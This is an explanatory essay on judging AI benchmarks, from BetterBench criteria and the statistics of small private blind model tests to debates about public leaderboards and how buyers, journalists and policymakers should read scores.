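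An earlier effort, *BetterBench* (2024), scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from published research and interviews with developers, users and benchmark makers. Sixteen of the benchmarks were for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that include language models. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, one of the researchers recalls wanting to build a benchmark and finding only one blog post on how to do it well. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) explains that the criteria follow a benchmark's life cycle. Fourteen concern design, such as whether subject experts took part, and 11 concern implementation.

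The original BetterBench scores are mostly of historical interest because they predate Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Pro and GDPx, but the criteria are still a useful checklist for people who build benchmarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* recommends a newer checklist, based on the review by Bean and colleagues, to anyone about to rely on a benchmark's results. This checklist puts more emphasis than BetterBench on whether a test measures what it claims to. One reason for it is that Bean and colleagues found 38% of benchmarks recycle items from existing tests or exams.

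There is little evidence that meeting such criteria makes a benchmark trustworthy. BetterBench defines a high-quality benchmark as one that is interpretable, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable. A benchmark could meet that definition and still have a faulty answer key. FrontierMath had expert authors, expert reviewers and private problems, yet 42% of its problems needed correction or removal. Human reviewers carefully screened SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI abandoned it 18 months later. These cases show that good procedures don't guarantee a sound benchmark, though they may still help, because benchmarks made without them may be worse.

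Someone could test whether a checklist identifies reliable benchmarks by scoring 50 benchmarks on it and having experts audit 100 random items from each. If benchmarks with higher checklist scores had fewer faulty items, the checklist would be worth trusting. Akhtar and colleagues came closest to this in their study of saturation, but they examined how long benchmarks last rather than whether their scores are right.

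### Testing models on one's own tasks

A reader can answer the first question better with a small private test than with any public benchmark, because the test items come from the reader's own work. Suppose a housing association is choosing between two models for drafting replies to tenants.

1. **Choose the tasks at random.** The association could take every tenth letter from the past three months. Letters that staff happen to remember are likely to be unusually difficult.
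2. **Write the marking standard before seeing any replies.** A reply about a repair might have to identify the fault, give the right deadline and promise nothing the association doesn't offer. The standard should also list the mistakes that mean an automatic fail.
3. **Run both models alike.** Each gets the same instructions and documents, in a new conversation for every letter, through the product and at the effort setting that staff would really use.
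4. **Hide the names.** Someone who won't be marking removes anything that identifies the model and tosses a coin to decide which reply comes first. The order matters because Arena voters tend to favour the answer on the left.
5. **Mark each reply, then choose the better one.** A second person should mark some of the same replies. If the two markers often disagree, the standard is too vague.

If staff use some of the letters to improve the instructions, they need fresh letters for the final comparison. Otherwise the instructions may suit the letters used to improve them better than they suit future letters.

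Testing a model on 20 letters gives only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. If it passes 15 of them, the 95% range for its success rate is 53% to 89%. If it passes 38 out of 50, the range is 63% to 86%. A perfect score can also be partly luck. A model that fails one letter in seven on average would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time, and one that fails one in 17 would pass all 50 about as often.

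In a blind comparison, two equally good models would produce a margin of at least 15 to 5 in 20 choices, or 33 to 17 in 50, less than 5% of the time. A smaller margin could easily be due to chance. The better one model really is, the more likely it is to reach these margins.

| How often markers would prefer the better model in the long run | Chance that 20 tasks show it | Chance that 50 tasks show it |
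|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 24% |
| 70% | 42% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% |

The gaps between leading models are often smaller than any in this table. On the Arena leaderboard described earlier, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 55% of the time, and it would take nearly 800 comparisons to detect a preference that small reliably. Pass-or-fail grades separate close models even less well. If both models pass or both fail on 40 of 50 letters, only the other ten can separate them, and one model would have to do better on at least nine of those.

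A test of 20 to 50 tasks is therefore good at showing that a model is unsuitable or that one is much better than another. It also lets staff see what kinds of mistake each model makes, which no leaderboard shows. It can't rank two strong models, so the association might as well choose the cheaper of the two. For example, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 4 points of Opus 5.5 on its index at about an eighth of the cost per task.

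Running some tasks several times is also worthwhile. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When these models had to succeed consistently across a whole group, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Someone who plans to use a model for thousands of letters should expect regular failures even after an almost perfect trial.

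### Whether public benchmarks deserve attention

A reader might reasonably ignore public benchmarks altogether if a private test is more relevant. Moritz Hardt, whose group ran the experiments on equal preparation, is one of the best-informed critics of public benchmarks. He believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

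In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings are the main thing benchmarks have to offer, because the scores themselves did not carry over from one data set to another. Researchers put test data online and competed over it for years, although statistical theory required them to keep it locked away. This should have ruined the results, but models that did better on ImageNet, the leading image recognition benchmark of the 2010s, also did better elsewhere. When researchers retrained the main models of the period on ImageNot, a data set built to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size, the ranking was the same.

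He argues that language models have weakened even the rankings, for three reasons. First, nobody knows how much each model has been trained for a given test. Second, models used as graders are biased in their own favour. When a new model is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would. Third, rankings that combine many tasks can change when someone adds irrelevant models.

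The last problem is that adding models to a leaderboard can reverse the order of two models already on it. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tests. Model A beats model B on the first two, and B beats A on the third, so A leads. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions are now first, first and fourth, while B's are second, second and first. B now leads with an average of 1.67 to A's 2, although neither model has changed. The Intelligence Index avoids this problem because it averages scores instead of positions.

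Burnham is more optimistic in the Epoch podcast and speaks of a golden age of benchmarking. He argues that benchmarks have more to measure now that models can do more. Saturation doesn't worry him much. GPQA took about two years to saturate, and he thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on release is useful because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. As long as people want AI to do tasks it can't yet do, someone can build a benchmark from those tasks.

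His colleague Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, agrees that benchmarks will remain necessary but is warier of drawing conclusions from them. In 2020, he would have expected a model that could answer GPQA questions to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, so new tests may keep disappointing people in the same way. Burnham replies that people expected too much, for instance from GDPval, whose tasks are too self-contained to show whether AI can do whole jobs.

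Hardt and Burnham differ most on whether a score carries over to similar tasks. Burnham's rule assumes that it does, while Hardt found that only the models' ranking carries over. The evidence supports Burnham when the new tasks closely match those in the benchmark, since the frontier models' scores fell little on newly written school math problems. It supports Hardt when the conditions change. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro but 15.8% on freelance projects, although it ranked above the same two competing models on both.

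Public benchmarks are useful for narrowing dozens of models down to three or four, but they are a poor way to choose among those that remain. Large differences in rank usually appear in other tests too. Public benchmarks also cover far more items than a small organisation could mark, so they provide the most precise measurements available.

### Choosing a product, reporting news and making policy

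A buyer needs to know how well a model does a particular job at a particular price, and the overall leader may not be the right choice. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, six models each led at least one of its nine benchmarks. The effort setting matters as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A buyer who reads about the 58 and then uses the low setting to save money will get performance closer to that of a much weaker model.

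A journalist usually has to judge a claim on the day of a launch, before outsiders have tested the model. The second, third and seventh questions are the most useful then. A journalist can accurately write "The company says its model scored 74.2% with tools", but should write "the model beats its rivals" only if the gap between the scores is larger than chance would explain and the models were tested with matching setups. Independent scores often follow within days, so a later report can compare them with the developer's.

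Policymakers more often need to know how capable a model is than which company is ahead, for example when deciding whether a model could help someone attack computer networks. For them, a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. A limit on the number of steps or a safety filter can hide a dangerous ability. Before relying on a low score, an official should ask whether the testers removed such limits and tried hard to get the model to succeed.

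Benchmarks already affect company decisions and regulation. OpenAI says its evaluations inform its choices about safety and release. BetterBench cites Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, as an example of regulation that depends on the quality of benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and warns against trusting benchmarks too much. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* says flawed benchmarks can also misdirect funding and research.

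*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors check every benchmark score in a model's release announcement, as they already do for some safety tests. The auditors would be nonprofits funded by AI companies, governments and donors. None would depend on a single funder, and the companies would hold no seats on their boards. These audits would deal with mismatched setups and selective reporting better than any reader could. They would not make a programming test relevant to a hospital, so an official would still have to read the test questions.
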